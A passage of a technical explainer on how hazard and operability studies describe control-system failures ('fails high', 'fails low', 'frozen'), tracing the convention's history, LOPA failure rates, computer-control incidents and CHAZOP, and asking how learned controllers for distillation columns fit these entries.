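# Control system failure as a cause in process HAZOP, and whether learned controllers fit

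## What is a HAZOP, and what is a learned controller?

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a review in which a team works through the design of an industrial plant one section at a time and asks how each section could depart from its design intent, why that might happen and what would result. *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, a 2022 review by Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, credits the method to Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, and links its spread to the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, which killed 28 people. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, calls HAZOP the most commonly used method of process hazard analysis in the world. A team has about three to eight people, including engineers, plant operators and an experienced chair. They work from the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing that shows the lines, vessels,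 valves and instruments. Primatech estimates that each section takes two to six hours.

A learned controller is control software, most often a neural network. Engineers fit its response to data, or let an algorithm find it by trial and error in a simulation, rather than writing it as a formula. A few learned controllers now run parts of real chemical plants, so HAZOP teams have to decide what to write about them.

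### One row of a HAZOP

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) include a worked study of an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from used solvent. The first row of the study begins with a node, which is the section of plant that the team examines at one time. In this row, the node is the line that feeds a distillation column. The team takes a guide word from a short standard list (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than) and combines it with a process parameter such as flow, pressure or temperature. "More" and "flow" give the deviation "high flow". A deviation is a departure from design intent, and beginners often confuse it with the causes and consequences listed in the same row. In Primatech's examples, a one-way valve fitted backwards is a cause of "no flow", and a leak is a consequence of fitting the wrong gasket.

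The next entry is the cause, which in the refinery study says only "Flow controller fault". The consequence is that too much feed enters the column, the liquid level rises and the temperature falls. The reboiler, the heater at the foot of the column, makes up the lost heat until it reaches its capacity. The liquid then rises high enough to flood the pipe that returns from the reboiler, and the column stops working. The safeguard box, where the team would list anything that prevents or lessens this, is empty. So the row ends with an action, which is to fit a high-flow alarm that does not depend on the flow controller. The instrument engineer, whose initials are beside the action, is responsible for getting it done.

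The team fills in the consequence box as if the safeguards had failed. Mocellin and colleagues tell teams to leave out protective systems that the design already contains, record the worst case, and only then enter the effect of existing safeguards and proposed actions. Safe Work Australia's *safety assessment* guidance on major incidents follows the same order, with consequences "without controls" first and the risk with controls afterwards. If a team writes "no consequence, the shutdown system closes the valve", readers can't tell how much depends on that system, and someone may later remove it or let its testing lapse. For this reason, the New South Wales Department of Planning wants safeguards recorded even where no action follows.

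The rule is easy to bend when ordinary control equipment protects the plant. In the second row of the refinery study, the feed pump stops, the column heats up, and the team writes "Not a problem", partly because the temperature controller will adjust the gas to the furnace. *Are your credits worthy*, a paper on how teams count their protections, distinguishes controls from safeguards. A control keeps the process inside its normal range, while a safeguard is meant to stop an event from growing into a loss after the controls have failed. The paper adds that teams quite often list a control as a safeguard.

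### Control loops, and the system that stands apart from them

A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller and an actuator, which is usually a valve. An operator or another program gives the controller a setpoint, the value the process variable should have. Suppose the setpoint for the temperature at some height in a column is 120 °C and the sensor reads 118 °C. The controller calculates the difference, called the error, and opens the steam valve a little. Most loops in the process industries use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, describes as three calculations on the error. One responds to its present size, one to its accumulated total and one to how fast it is changing.

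How far the temperature finally moves for each unit of change in the controller's output is the gain. If one more percent of valve opening ends up warming that point by 0.5 °C, the gain is +0.5 °C per percent. A valve that admitted cold liquid would have a negative gain, and its controller would have to act in the opposite sense. (Engineers also use "gain" for a tuning constant inside the controller, which is a different number.)

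These loops, together with the computers that run them and the screens operators use to monitor them, make up the basic process control system, or BPCS. The safety instrumented system, or SIS, is separate and has its own sensors, logic and valves. It shuts off the steam if, for example, the column pressure passes a fixed limit, but it does not hold the process at a setpoint. The two systems are separate so that a fault that upsets the process does not also disable the protection. The New South Wales guidelines also point out that daily operation tests the control functions "on the run", whereas a safety function may go a long time without having to act, so a fault in it can go unnoticed.

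Learned controllers belong to the BPCS rather than the SIS. In a HAZOP, they are therefore possible causes of a deviation, and the SIS is one of the safeguards against it.

### A column with two handles

A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling point. Feed enters partway up. At the bottom, steam in the reboiler boils part of the liquid and sends vapour up the column. At the top, a condenser turns the vapour back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as the top product, and the rest, called reflux, returns to the column and runs down over a stack of trays against the rising vapour. The light component collects at the top and the heavy one at the bottom. In the running example, one learned controller sets both the reflux flow and the reboiler steam.

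More reflux washes heavy component out of the rising vapour, so the top product gets purer. The extra liquid also carries light component down, so the bottom product gets less pure. More steam boils light component out of the bottom product, which gets purer, but drives heavy component up into the top product, which gets less pure. Reflux also adds to the liquid flowing down the column, while steam adds to the vapour flowing up and to the load on the condenser. The trays can pass only so much of either, and beyond a certain rate the vapour holds the liquid up and the column floods.

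Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, trained a learned controller on a simulated column of this kind, using a model that boils down to four gains. In scaled units, once the column has settled:

change in light component at the top = 0.878 × (change in reflux) − 0.864 × (change in boilup)

change in light component at the bottom = 1.082 × (change in reflux) − 1.096 × (change in boilup)

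Boilup is the vapour rate that the steam produces. Spielberg and colleagues print the two labels with boilup first, but the signs fit only if reflux comes first, because more boiling cannot enrich both products in the light component. Four moves calculated from these equations show how differently the column responds to different combinations of reflux and boilup.

| Move | Light component, top product | Light component, bottom product | Traffic in the column |
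|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux up 1 | +0.878 (purer) | +1.082 (less pure) | more liquid |
| Boilup up 1 | −0.864 (less pure) | −1.096 (purer) | more vapour |
| Both up 1 | +0.014 | −0.014 | more of both |
| Reflux up 1, boilup down 1 | +1.742 | +2.178 | more liquid, less vapour |

Moving the two flows in opposite directions changes the products about 140 times as much as moving them together. Moving them together has little effect on the products but still fills the column with liquid and vapour.

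### One controller in place of two loops

The older arrangement would give this column two single loops that act independently. One measures the top composition and adjusts the reflux, and the other measures the bottom composition and adjusts the steam. With the gains above, the top loop must add 1.14 units of reflux to raise the light component at the top by one unit, which also puts 1.23 extra units of light component into the bottom product. The bottom loop corrects this by adding 1.12 units of boilup, which lowers the light component at the top by 0.97 of a unit. After one round of corrections, only about 3% of the original increase at the top remains, and the top loop has to correct again.

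A multivariable controller reads both compositions and calculates both flows together. For the same request, one unit more at the top and no change at the bottom, solving the equations once gives 40.1 units more reflux and 39.6 units more boilup. A real column would not follow the linear model that far, because the model describes only small movements around one operating point. Large joint moves of several valves are still part of this controller's normal work, and a person who watched only one of the flows would have trouble telling a correction from a fault.

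Multivariable control is decades older than learned control. Its usual industrial form is advanced process control, which Yokogawa describes as a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and sends setpoints to the PID loops in real time. Engineers normally get that model from tests on the plant, and they can read its gains in a table.

### What "learned" can mean

The simplest learned controller is a network that takes in measurements and directly sets valve positions or setpoints. Engineers can train it on records of what operators or an older controller did in similar conditions. Yokogawa lists a product of roughly this type, which uses past control data to calculate the target values that operators previously entered by hand.

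A network can also replace only the process model inside an optimising controller. At each time step, such a controller predicts how the plant would respond to various sequences of moves, picks the sequence that best meets its objective within the stated limits, and carries out the first move. If the model is a network, a bad output starts as a bad prediction, and the limits on the outputs stay written out where an engineer can check them. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes a plant that has partly adopted this approach. Evonik, a German chemical company, built models from more than a million simulations combined with equations for the thermodynamics and kinetics. It uses one of them in a dashboard that recommends operating conditions for a distillation that recovers 1-butene. Daily steam use fell by 6% on average after Evonik introduced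 the dashboard. Operators still review the recommendations before they change anything, although Evonik is developing an automatic transfer to the control system.

Reinforcement learning needs no record of good control. An algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action, to collect more reward. For their column, Spielberg and colleagues set the reward to minus the sum of each product's distance from its setpoint. One neural network, the actor, set the reflux and boilup. Another, the critic, estimated the long-run reward of each choice, and training shifted the actor towards choices with higher estimates. After 5,000 training episodes, the controller brought both products to their setpoints within 75 simulated minutes from a variety of starting points.

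Because of its lopsided gains, the column can hardly reach pairs of setpoints more than 0.5 apart, so Spielberg and colleagues trained the controller only on pairs within that range. They note that requesting a pair outside the reachable band would drive the outputs to their limits. The critic is not used after training. The remaining actor is again a network that takes in measurements and outputs flows, and its weights contain no table of gains for a HAZOP team to read.

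That was a simulation, but the same approach has been used on real columns. In early 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation column in Japan for 35 days. Operators had previously done the task by hand because neither PID loops nor advanced control could handle it. The companies trained the controller's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, on a simulator built from the plant's design information and checked it against past and live data. They kept the existing interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) in place and planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after nearly a year of field testing, with no problems observed and 40% less steam used than under manual control. These are the companies' own figures, and a year without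 problems on one column is weak evidence about rare failures.

Yokogawa (2025) has since put several coordinated controllers of this kind in direct control of acid gas removal at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes the algorithm as working "without predefined models". That can be true only of the running controller, because the same article reports that engineers trained it on a detailed simulator, which is a model. The controller could therefore have learned any errors in the simulator.

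### Valves or setpoints

Any of these controllers can either move the valve itself, as the one at JSR did, or send a setpoint to an ordinary PID loop that moves the valve. In the column example, the second arrangement would mean two flow loops, one for reflux and one for steam. These loops correct for changes in supply pressure, and they hold the last setpoint received if the learned controller stops sending. Engineers can also cap the setpoints the loops accept. None of this helps when a setpoint is wrong but within the cap, because the loop will accurately hold the flow at the wrong value and every instrument on it will look healthy.

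A HAZOP team would usually list two causes for this column, a fault in reflux control and a fault in steam control. For each, it would assume that the output goes to its maximum, drops to its minimum or freezes while the other flow behaves normally. But one learned controller sets both flows, and its errors can take other forms. Do the usual entries still cover the worst that such a controller can do, and if not, what should the team write instead?

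## What does "controller fails high, low or frozen" mean, and where did it come from?

The usual entries, "fails high", "fails low" and "frozen", mean that a controller's output has gone to its maximum, gone to its minimum or stopped changing, but they don't record the cause. Some teams use the same words for the sensor reading instead, which can reverse the direction the valve moves. The three terms appear separately in documents from 1974 onwards, and nobody seems to have made them a rule as a set. The explanation for why they caught on is partly inferred from the equipment plants had at the time.

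### From a phenol plant to a published worksheet

The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz* traces HAZOP to Ken Gee, a production manager at ICI, rather than to Kletz, the ICI engineer who wrote the first book on it and is sometimes credited with inventing it. Gee applied "critical examination", a technique ICI used for questioning management decisions, to the design of a new phenol plant. Three people met three days a week for four months, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). Rausand (2005) dates the work to 1963, and Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, to 1964. Crawley regards Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell as the real instigators because they led the first trial of the fully developed method, on a boiler plant in 1968.

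By Crawley's account, ICI wanted to examine the steady state of large continuous plants. In a steady state every flow has one normal value, and the obvious deviations are more flow, less flow and no flow. A control fault then amounts to a valve that is too far open or too far shut.

H. G. Lawley of ICI published the HAZOP method in *Chemical Engineering Progress* in April 1974. His example was the feed section of a proposed plant for olefine dimerisation, a reaction that joins small alkene molecules in pairs. That September, ICI's *Safety Newsletter No 68* printed a drawing of the section and invited readers to find what was wrong with it. In the design, a pump sends a mixture of alkenes and alkanes down a half-mile pipeline into a tank, where suspended water settles out. Operators drain the water by hand at intervals because it harms the reaction. The hydrocarbon then passes through a heat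 exchanger and a preheater to the reactor.

On Lawley's worksheet, one cause of "more flow" into the settling tank is "LCV fails open", where LCV is the level control valve. The consequence is that the tank overfills. The entry names the valve and not the controller. A broken valve, a wrong controller output or a level transmitter that reads too low could each leave the valve open and overfill the tank, so the team didn't need to distinguish between them to fill in the consequence box.

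The wording could easily have spread into general use from one company, ICI. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* lists a guide by Knowlton and Shipley of ICI in 1976, one from the Chemical Industries Association in 1977 and another by Knowlton in 1981. Lihou (1990), in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*, adds that the 1977 guide was based on a report by Knowlton and Shipley. According to SCI, ICI tutors also taught the first courses outside the company, in 1974. But Lihou also found that by 1990 practice in various industries had moved a long way from the early papers, so the 1977 guide can't account for everything on a modern worksheet.

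Regulators later required HAZOPs to cover control failure but did not settle how to describe it. The New South Wales Department of Planning expects a HAZOP report to satisfy the authorities that the team has addressed hazards from control failures. Its own worked example, a kerosene refinery study, uses the words "Flow controller fault", so the reader has to infer from the deviation whether the controller failed high or low.

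### Why the words suited the hardware

In a typical pneumatic control valve, compressed air pushes against a spring. If the air fails, the spring drives the valve to one end of its travel, and the designer chooses which end. Los Alamos National Laboratory's design guide *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006) gives the example of a heat exchanger in which high temperature is the danger. A steam valve should need air to open, so that it shuts when the air fails, while a refrigerant valve should need air to close, so that it opens. Each valve therefore has a known fail position, which a HAZOP team can copy into the cause column.

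A failure elsewhere in the loop can push the same valve the opposite way. Suppose the exchanger's temperature transmitter uses a common air signal range, with 3 psi representing 0 °C and 15 psi representing 200 °C (the temperature scale is invented). At a setpoint of 120 °C the signal is 10.2 psi. If the tube to the controller breaks, the signal drops to zero, which corresponds to an extremely cold exchanger. The controller opens the steam valve, but the signal does not recover, so the integral part of the calculation keeps accumulating error and raises the output until the valve is fully open. As LANL points out, a high-temperature alarm on the same signal does not sound. The recommended remedy is a transmitter whose signal falls as the temperature rises, so that a broken tube corresponds to a hot exchanger and the controller shuts the steam valve.

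If the tube instead leaks slowly and the signal drops by 1.2 psi, the controller adds steam until the signal is back at 10.2 psi. The true temperature is then 140 °C, but the display still shows 120 °C. The steam valve is somewhat further open than it should be, but far from the end of its travel. A low-signal alarm would not help because, according to LANL, it catches only an abrupt loss.

"Frozen" describes a valve whose stem sticks, or a controller whose output stops updating. Lihou names a sticking level control valve as a cause of gas breakthrough, in which high-pressure gas leaves a separator through the liquid outlet and enters equipment that may not be built for that pressure. The stuck valve does no harm until something else changes. The level holds while 10 m³ of liquid enters and leaves each hour, but if the feed drops to 6 m³ an hour and the valve still passes 10, a reserve of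 2 m³ above the outlet drains in half an hour.

If the sensor reading freezes instead of the output, the valve keeps moving. For example, if the reading sticks at 119 °C with the setpoint at 120 °C, and integral action opens the valve by 0.2% of its travel per minute for each degree of error, a half-open steam valve will be fully open after 250 minutes. So "temperature sensor frozen" and "temperature controller frozen" are different causes, and the sensor fault ends up as "fails high".

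Each controller of the older kind was also a separate instrument with one input and one output, so a fault inside it moved one valve. Fully open, fully closed and stuck cover nearly all the ways a sudden fault could leave that valve. This explains the convention in hindsight, but it isn't evidence that Lawley or his colleagues reasoned this way. The LANL guide supports only part of the list, since its scope excludes both faults inside instruments and valves that hold their last position. It also tells designers to acknowledge that the failure mode of some digital controllers is "unpredictable", which doesn't fit easily under high, low or frozen.

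### Faults with a plus or minus sign

In the 1990s, researchers at Loughborough University and their industrial partners tried to automate the routine part of a HAZOP, which required writing out the faults explicitly for a program. *Computer-Aided Hazard Identification*, by Larkin, Rushton and colleagues, describes a package called HAZID, which contains a small model of each type of equipment. Each model is a signed directed graph, a network of process variables joined by arrows. A plus sign on the arrow from X to Y means that a change in X moves Y in the same direction, and a minus sign means that it moves Y in the opposite direction.

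Faults are extra starting points in the network. In the model of a pipe, an arrow with a minus sign runs from "leak to environment" to the pressure, which means that a leak lowers the pressure. The arrow applies only if the pipe is above atmospheric pressure. The program joins the equipment models into one network for the plant. Given a deviation such as "more flow", it searches the arrows for faults that could cause the deviation and for harm that could follow.

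Lawley's row would fit this format well. "Level control valve fails open" has a plus arrow to the flow into the tank, which has a plus arrow to the level, and a high level leads to the consequence "tank overfills". "Fails closed" would have a minus arrow to the same flow. A valve that sticks in place has no sign, because by itself it neither raises nor lowers the flow.

Larkin and colleagues found plain signs too crude even for ordinary equipment, so they added codes for effects that work in only one direction. For example, in a column with a gas inlet near the bottom, liquid that rises above the inlet reduces the gas flow, but a fall in the liquid does not normally increase it. McCoy (1999), in *Combining Qualitative and Quantitative Reasoning to support Hazard Identification by Computer*, lists further problems with the same program. The graph represents only two deviations, and circular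 paths make its predictions ambiguous. A control loop is one such path, running from sensor to controller to valve to process and back to the sensor.

The program's worst problem was that it reported hazards indiscriminately. Because it had no magnitudes, it treated any fault that raised a pressure as able to burst any vessel along the path. McCoy attached numerical limits to the deviations so that the program could check whether a fault was large enough to cause the harm. For example, if a pump can reach at most 8 bar and the vessel is rated for 10 bar, the program rules the scenario out. Human teams make this check from experience, usually without writing it down.

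### When "fails high" means less flow

By 2008 the phrase appeared in the cause column much as it does today. Feltoe (2008), in *Adding Failure Effects to HAZOP*, proposed that teams list every equipment and control failure on a line before starting on the guide words. He had used this order in about 100 studies. He argues mainly that teams tire and stop thinking when they reach "High Flow" for the 57th time. He concedes that a conscientious team would find the same causes from the guide words alone.

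His example is a debutaniser, a distillation column that removes butane from condensate (a light liquid hydrocarbon). FC-1 controls the feed flow, TC-1 the temperature on the third tray and LC-1 the liquid level at the bottom. The last column of the table below shows what the same entry would mean to a reader who took "high" or "low" to describe the valve opening.

| Entry | What the valve does | Result and risk on Feltoe's worksheet | If the word described the valve opening |
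|---|---|---|---|
| FC-1 fails high | Feed valve closes | Reduced throughput, low risk | Too much feed |
| FC-1 fails low | Feed valve opens | Possible flooding and off-specification products, high risk | Too little feed |
| TC-1 fails high | Hot-oil valve closes | Bottom product too cold, butane escapes from storage, medium risk | Bottom product too hot |
| LC-1 fails high | Outlet valve opens | Level falls, heater tubes exposed and may fail, high risk | The same |

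In Feltoe's worksheet, "high" refers to the reading. A flow reading that is too high makes the controller close the valve, so "FC-1 fails high" appears under low flow. The level loop is the exception. Its valve lets liquid out, so a high reading makes the controller open it. The two meanings conflict when opening the valve raises the measured variable (positive gain) and agree when opening it lowers the variable (negative gain).

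Confusing the two meanings can put a safeguard in the wrong place. Feltoe's team rated "FC-1 fails high" as low risk and "FC-1 fails low" as high risk, and asked for new temperature alarms because of the latter. An engineer who later read the rows with the other meaning would conclude that flooding the column was low risk and starving it was high risk. Writing "feed flow reading too low, feed valve opens fully" would take a few more words but make the meaning clear.

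Feltoe also maintains that a team need not consider the control valve separately. In his view, a transmitter failure gives "the loop's worst case" because the operator will not know it has happened, so a row for the valve only repeats the transmitter row. He is right about the size of the final flow. Suppose a flow loop has a setpoint of 100 m³ an hour and its valve passes 180 when fully open. If the transmitter goes dead and reads zero, the controller opens the valve all the way and the flow reaches 180, exactly as if the valve itself had failed open.

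But this failure is visible, because the screen shows a flow of zero against a setpoint of 100. He has in mind an offset, where the transmitter reads a fixed amount too high or too low and the controller still holds the reading at the setpoint. If the transmitter reads 20 m³ an hour too low, the true flow settles at 120. The offset would have to reach 80 before the flow was at its maximum while the screen still showed 100. Smaller offsets are also hidden, but they change the flow less. Calling transmitter failure the worst case therefore combines the maximum flow caused by a zero reading with the hidden error caused by an offset.

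The two faults also leave different safeguards working. If the transmitter fails, an alarm on it is useless, but the operator can still put the controller in manual and close the valve. If the valve jams open, the alarm still works, but a command to close the valve has no effect. A team that writes a row only for the transmitter may therefore credit a response that depends on the jammed valve. The valve should have its own row wherever a safeguard needs it to move.

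Feltoe openly records effects rather than mechanisms. If an effect is serious and likely enough, the team can ask for a study of its failure modes afterwards. In practice this is close to the black-box assumption, where a team ignores how a controller works and assumes it could send any output within the actuator limits. He also assumes that all design calculations are correct, so a wrongly sized valve is not a failure for the HAZOP to raise. A strict reading of that rule would also exclude a controller that works as designed when the design is wrong.

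### One failure in ten years

Lawley's example did not include a frequency. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) later added numbers, multiplying how often a cause occurs by the probability that each protection against it fails. Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026) dates the first book on the method to 2001. A committee of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, had worked on it since 1997.

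Teaching slides from Purdue University give 0.1 failures a year, or one in ten years, as the typical rate for a control loop, and use the same figure for pumps and compressors. If the control loop on a tank like Lawley's fails at this rate, the operator fails to act on a separate high-level alarm one time in ten, and a safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred, the tank overfills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. According to the slides, the team should not count equipment from the failed loop as a protection, because it has already assumed that this equipment does not work.

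IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, sets a related limit. Under clause 8.2.2, a team may not assume that dangerous failures of the basic process control system start an event less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is 0.088 times a year, or about once in 11 years. The familiar figure of 0.1 a year is slightly more cautious. A team could not claim one failure in 20 years, because 0.05 a year is below the limit.

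The floor limits what a company may claim for equipment it has not designed and maintained as a safety system, and neither number is a measurement of any particular controller. HSE, the British safety regulator, applies the same limit. If the case for a plant's safety depends on a control system failing less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, that system counts as safety related and has to meet the stricter requirements. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* calls the clause probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard, and says complaints about it still come up in every LOPA meeting.

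The 0.1 also covers the whole loop, including the sensor and the valve. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* cites industry experience that the logic solver, the computer that runs the control calculation, is still working in 99 of 100 loop failures. On that estimate, the computer accounts for about 0.001 failures a year. This includes only computers that break down, whereas the failure to worry about in a learned controller is a working computer that calculates a bad output. A team that uses 0.1 for a learned controller is therefore using a figure that mostly reflects sensor and valve failures.

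The single figure also doesn't distinguish between failing high, low and frozen, although the consequences can differ as much as they do for FC-1. HSE asks designers to consider both the failure rates and the failure modes of ordinary control systems whose faults place demands on the safety system, and the single figure gives only the rate.

### What the entry leaves out

"LCV fails open" does not specify how far the valve opens, how fast, when, for how long, or what else the controller does meanwhile. How much this matters depends on the plant. Suppose a settling tank has 30 m³ of spare volume and a steady outflow of 40 m³ an hour. Its inlet valve normally passes 40 m³ an hour but can pass 70.

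| Left out | Case | Time until the tank overfills |
|---|---|---|
| (entry as usually read) | Valve goes fully open at once and stays there | 1 hour |
| Size | Inflow rises only to 50 | 3 hours |
| Rate | Inflow rises evenly to 70 over two hours | 2 hours |
| Timing | Valve goes fully open when only 10 m³ is spare | 20 minutes |
| Duration | Valve goes fully open but recovers after 20 minutes | Does not overfill |
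| Other outputs | Valve goes fully open and the same controller cuts the outflow to 30 | 45 minutes |

The usual reading, that the valve opens fully at once, is harsher than the cases for size, rate and duration, so a team that plans for it has covered those cases for this tank. The team has not covered a fault that starts when the tank is nearly full, though an experienced team would probably ask about that. The outflow case is different because a controller that sets both flows can cut the outflow, while a single-loop level controller has no second output to do so.

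## What did HAZOP miss when computers took over plant control?

Computer control gave HAZOP teams a new cause to consider: a controller could run exactly as its programmers intended and still do the wrong thing for the plant. The terms "fails high", "fails low" and "frozen" describe this cause badly. Investigators recorded many such incidents from the late 1980s onwards, all involving ordinary programs that people had written. There is much less evidence about whether HAZOP teams had looked for these faults and missed them. Two cases show this directly: a batch reactor in England and a fertiliser plant. The account of the fertiliser plant comes from people promoting a rival method.

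### What British inspectors found

In the late 1980s HSE began to log accidents and incidents that involved a failure of a computerised control system or of its operators. *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant*, by Jones of HSE's Technology Division, describes the first fifty or so reports. They covered only a few months because HSE's older records contained too little detail about the control system.

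About half of the incidents involved software. The causes included inadequate specifications, programmers who had not understood how the process behaves over time, and unauthorised changes to the program. About a third of the incidents involved the interaction between operators and the computer, such as a display that gave ambiguous information. About a third involved maintenance, including attempts to defeat interlocks. Only ten percent were traced to the computer hardware, such as errors on a circuit board. These shares add up to well over 100%, so some incidents must have been counted in more than one category.

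Hardware faults fit the old worksheet entries best, but software incidents outnumbered hardware ones by about five to one. A failure rate based on computer breakdowns would leave out most of these incidents.

About two years later, in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, Jones sorted an early group of HSE's reports by cause and gave a minimum share for each cause.

| Cause | Share of incidents | What the reports pointed to |
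|---|---|---|
| Poor safety integrity | over 30% | No back-up or safety devices |
| Poor maintenance | over 15% | Incorrect reassembly |
| Poor functional specification | over 10% | Hazards that nobody had recognised |
| Poor design and implementation | over 10% | Components with inadequate ratings |
| Poor control of modifications | over 10% | Sloppy management |
| Poor installation | over 5% | Workmanship, lack of protection |
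| Poor operation | over 5% | Training, understanding |
| Poor decommissioning | over 1% | Planning, checking |

The largest group consists of plants that had nothing to catch a wrong output, whatever had produced it. This fits the advice in the earlier paper, where Jones thought it wise to assume that software will contain faults and to design the whole system accordingly. A HAZOP team that supposes the worst of every output, and then asks what would stop the harm, is doing roughly that. (Jones also complains of a "black-box" syndrome, but means something else by it. The companies in question believed they had no more problems because a computer was running the plant.)

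This evidence does not prove that HAZOP teams overlooked the faults, because Jones does not report how many of the plants had been through a HAZOP. Jones suspected that the companies had not followed HSE's recommended procedure, which begins with a hazard assessment, so some of the incidents may have happened at plants where nobody had properly assessed the hazards. Jones also does not count the computer-controlled plants that ran without trouble, so the figures show the mix of causes but not how often each one occurs.

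Love was less worried, writing in *Safety and Computer Control*, a paper from the same symposium series, that no major incident had yet been directly attributable to computer control as such. Love blamed disasters like Flixborough and Bhopal on process factors such as lack of understanding, poor design and ineffective management. The disagreement is partly about how to classify causes. If a programmer misunderstands a reaction and writes a bad control sequence, Jones counts that as a software problem, while Love could count it as a lack of understanding.

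When Jones wrote the second paper, an engineer could in theory follow a control program's logic step by step. In it, Jones expressed unease about newer systems that relied on value judgements and weighted preferences, and about the "neural computers" that were supposed to come next, because companies were still neglecting simple procedures for the first generation.

### A reactor accident in which nothing broke

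Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, retell an accident that Kletz described in 1982. At a batch reactor in England, one computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser that removed the heat. The specification required the computer to sound an alarm and leave its outputs unchanged if it detected a fault in the plant. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

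No component had failed, and the software did what its specification required. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this is typical. In her view, software fails only when the computer running it fails, which is rare today. It causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. The developers either made wrong or incomplete assumptions about the plant or did not provide for a state it could enter. Leveson and Stephanopoulos object to fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes) with a box that reads "Software Fails", because a program is a design and it is unclear what it would mean for a design to fail.

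A HAZOP team could accept all of this and still write a useful row. "Cooling water control frozen" describes quite well what the computer did, and the consequence, "reactor overheats", follows whether the cause is a stuck valve or an instruction in the program. But the reactor overheats only if the control freezes at certain moments. Suppose the reactor holds 5,000 kg of liquid, each kilogram needs 2 kJ to warm by one degree, and the reaction gives off 600 kW once the catalyst is in (these figures are invented). If the computer holds the cooling water at its full rate, which removes 600 kW, the temperature doesn't change. If it holds the flow at the rate it had at the start of the increase, which removes only 100 kW, the other 500 kW heats the reactor by 3 °C a minute.

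The team would probably also get the frequency wrong. A water valve rarely sticks in the few minutes after a catalyst addition, but this program would hold the valve whenever a fault signal arrived in those minutes, even one about a gearbox. Most teams would list the operators as a safeguard, but they were busy investigating the oil alarm that had stopped the cooling and did not notice the temperature.

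This reactor had been through a HAZOP. Kletz found that the people involved did not understand what went on inside the computer, while the programmers were unsure what it meant to keep the variables as they were. The HAZOP therefore missed the problem, although a single question to the programmers might have prevented this.

### From incident reports to review questions

For a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, *The Integration of Hazard Evaluation Procedures and Requirements Engineering*, Broomfield (1997) set out to collect questions of that kind. Two organisations, one in the process industry and one in avionics, supplied more than 300 incident reports, some of them extremely short. One process report records only that a sequence started prematurely, that its "permissives" (the conditions that must hold before it may start) were incomplete, and that the cause was in the application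 software.

For each incident, Broomfield drew the events on a diagram, worked back from the effect, and wrote down what someone could have asked during development to prevent it. The premature sequence led to four questions:

- What conditions must hold before the task starts?
- How does the team know that it has found all of them?
- How does the task start?
- What keeps it from starting unintentionally?

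Broomfield removed repeated questions, split up those that were too complex, and continued until further incidents produced hardly any new ones. The final set has more than 150 questions, including how the system detects that a task has received no input and what prevents an operator from ignoring an alarm.

The thesis sorts the ways these systems fail into thirteen classes. Some would be familiar to any HAZOP team, such as an actuator signal that is too high or too low, or an actuator that is frozen or jammed. Others have no counterpart among the usual three entries. A task can fail to start, start incorrectly, fail to stop or stop at the wrong time. A signal can change too fast or too slowly. An actuator can hunt, meaning it keeps swinging back and forth instead of settling. A display can stop updating, so the valve may be working correctly while the operator sees a false reading.

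Broomfield's classes have no counts, so a team can't use them to decide where to spend its time. Broomfield had no functional specification or software code for any of the incidents, and had to assume some of the steps. Broomfield also concedes in the thesis that nobody has proved the questions complete. Still, the questions came from incidents in two very different industries, so they are less likely to reflect the habits of one plant or supplier.

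### Why computers got a HAZOP of their own

By the early 1990s several groups were adapting HAZOP to computers, in what is now usually called a CHAZOP, for computer (or control) hazard and operability study. The ordinary method did not work well for computers because it starts from the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows which valve a controller moves but not the program that decides when to move it. A team also cannot combine every process deviation with every state of the computer's inputs and outputs because, as Broomfield warns, there are too many combinations. Twenty on/off signals alone have about a million combinations of values.

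A CHAZOP therefore examines the computer's tasks and the data that passes between them. Broomfield describes a version by Chudleigh and Clare (1993) that has its own guide words. Those for tasks are "failure", "error", "wrong process" and "interrupted", and those for data flows include "corrupted", "none" and "wrong source". Burns and Pitblado (1993) added a part for human operators, covering cases where they receive no information, too much or too little, or where they take no action or the wrong one.

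For the English reactor, a process HAZOP would ask what happens if there is less cooling water. A CHAZOP would take the task "increase the cooling water after adding catalyst", apply the guide word "interrupted", and ask what could stop the program halfway and where that would leave the valve. The team would then have had good reason to ask about the rule for alarms. It would still need the process HAZOP to find out how hot the reactor gets, so *How CHAZOP & HAZOP Complement Each Other* (2024), an online introduction, presents the two studies as complementary.

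### The fertiliser plant

In the most direct test of an expert HAZOP on a computer-controlled process, which Leveson summarises, Jamal and colleagues (2022) compared the HAZOP with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In STPA, a team draws the plant as a hierarchy of controllers and the things they control, asks which commands would be unsafe in which circumstances, and looks for reasons a controller might give those commands.

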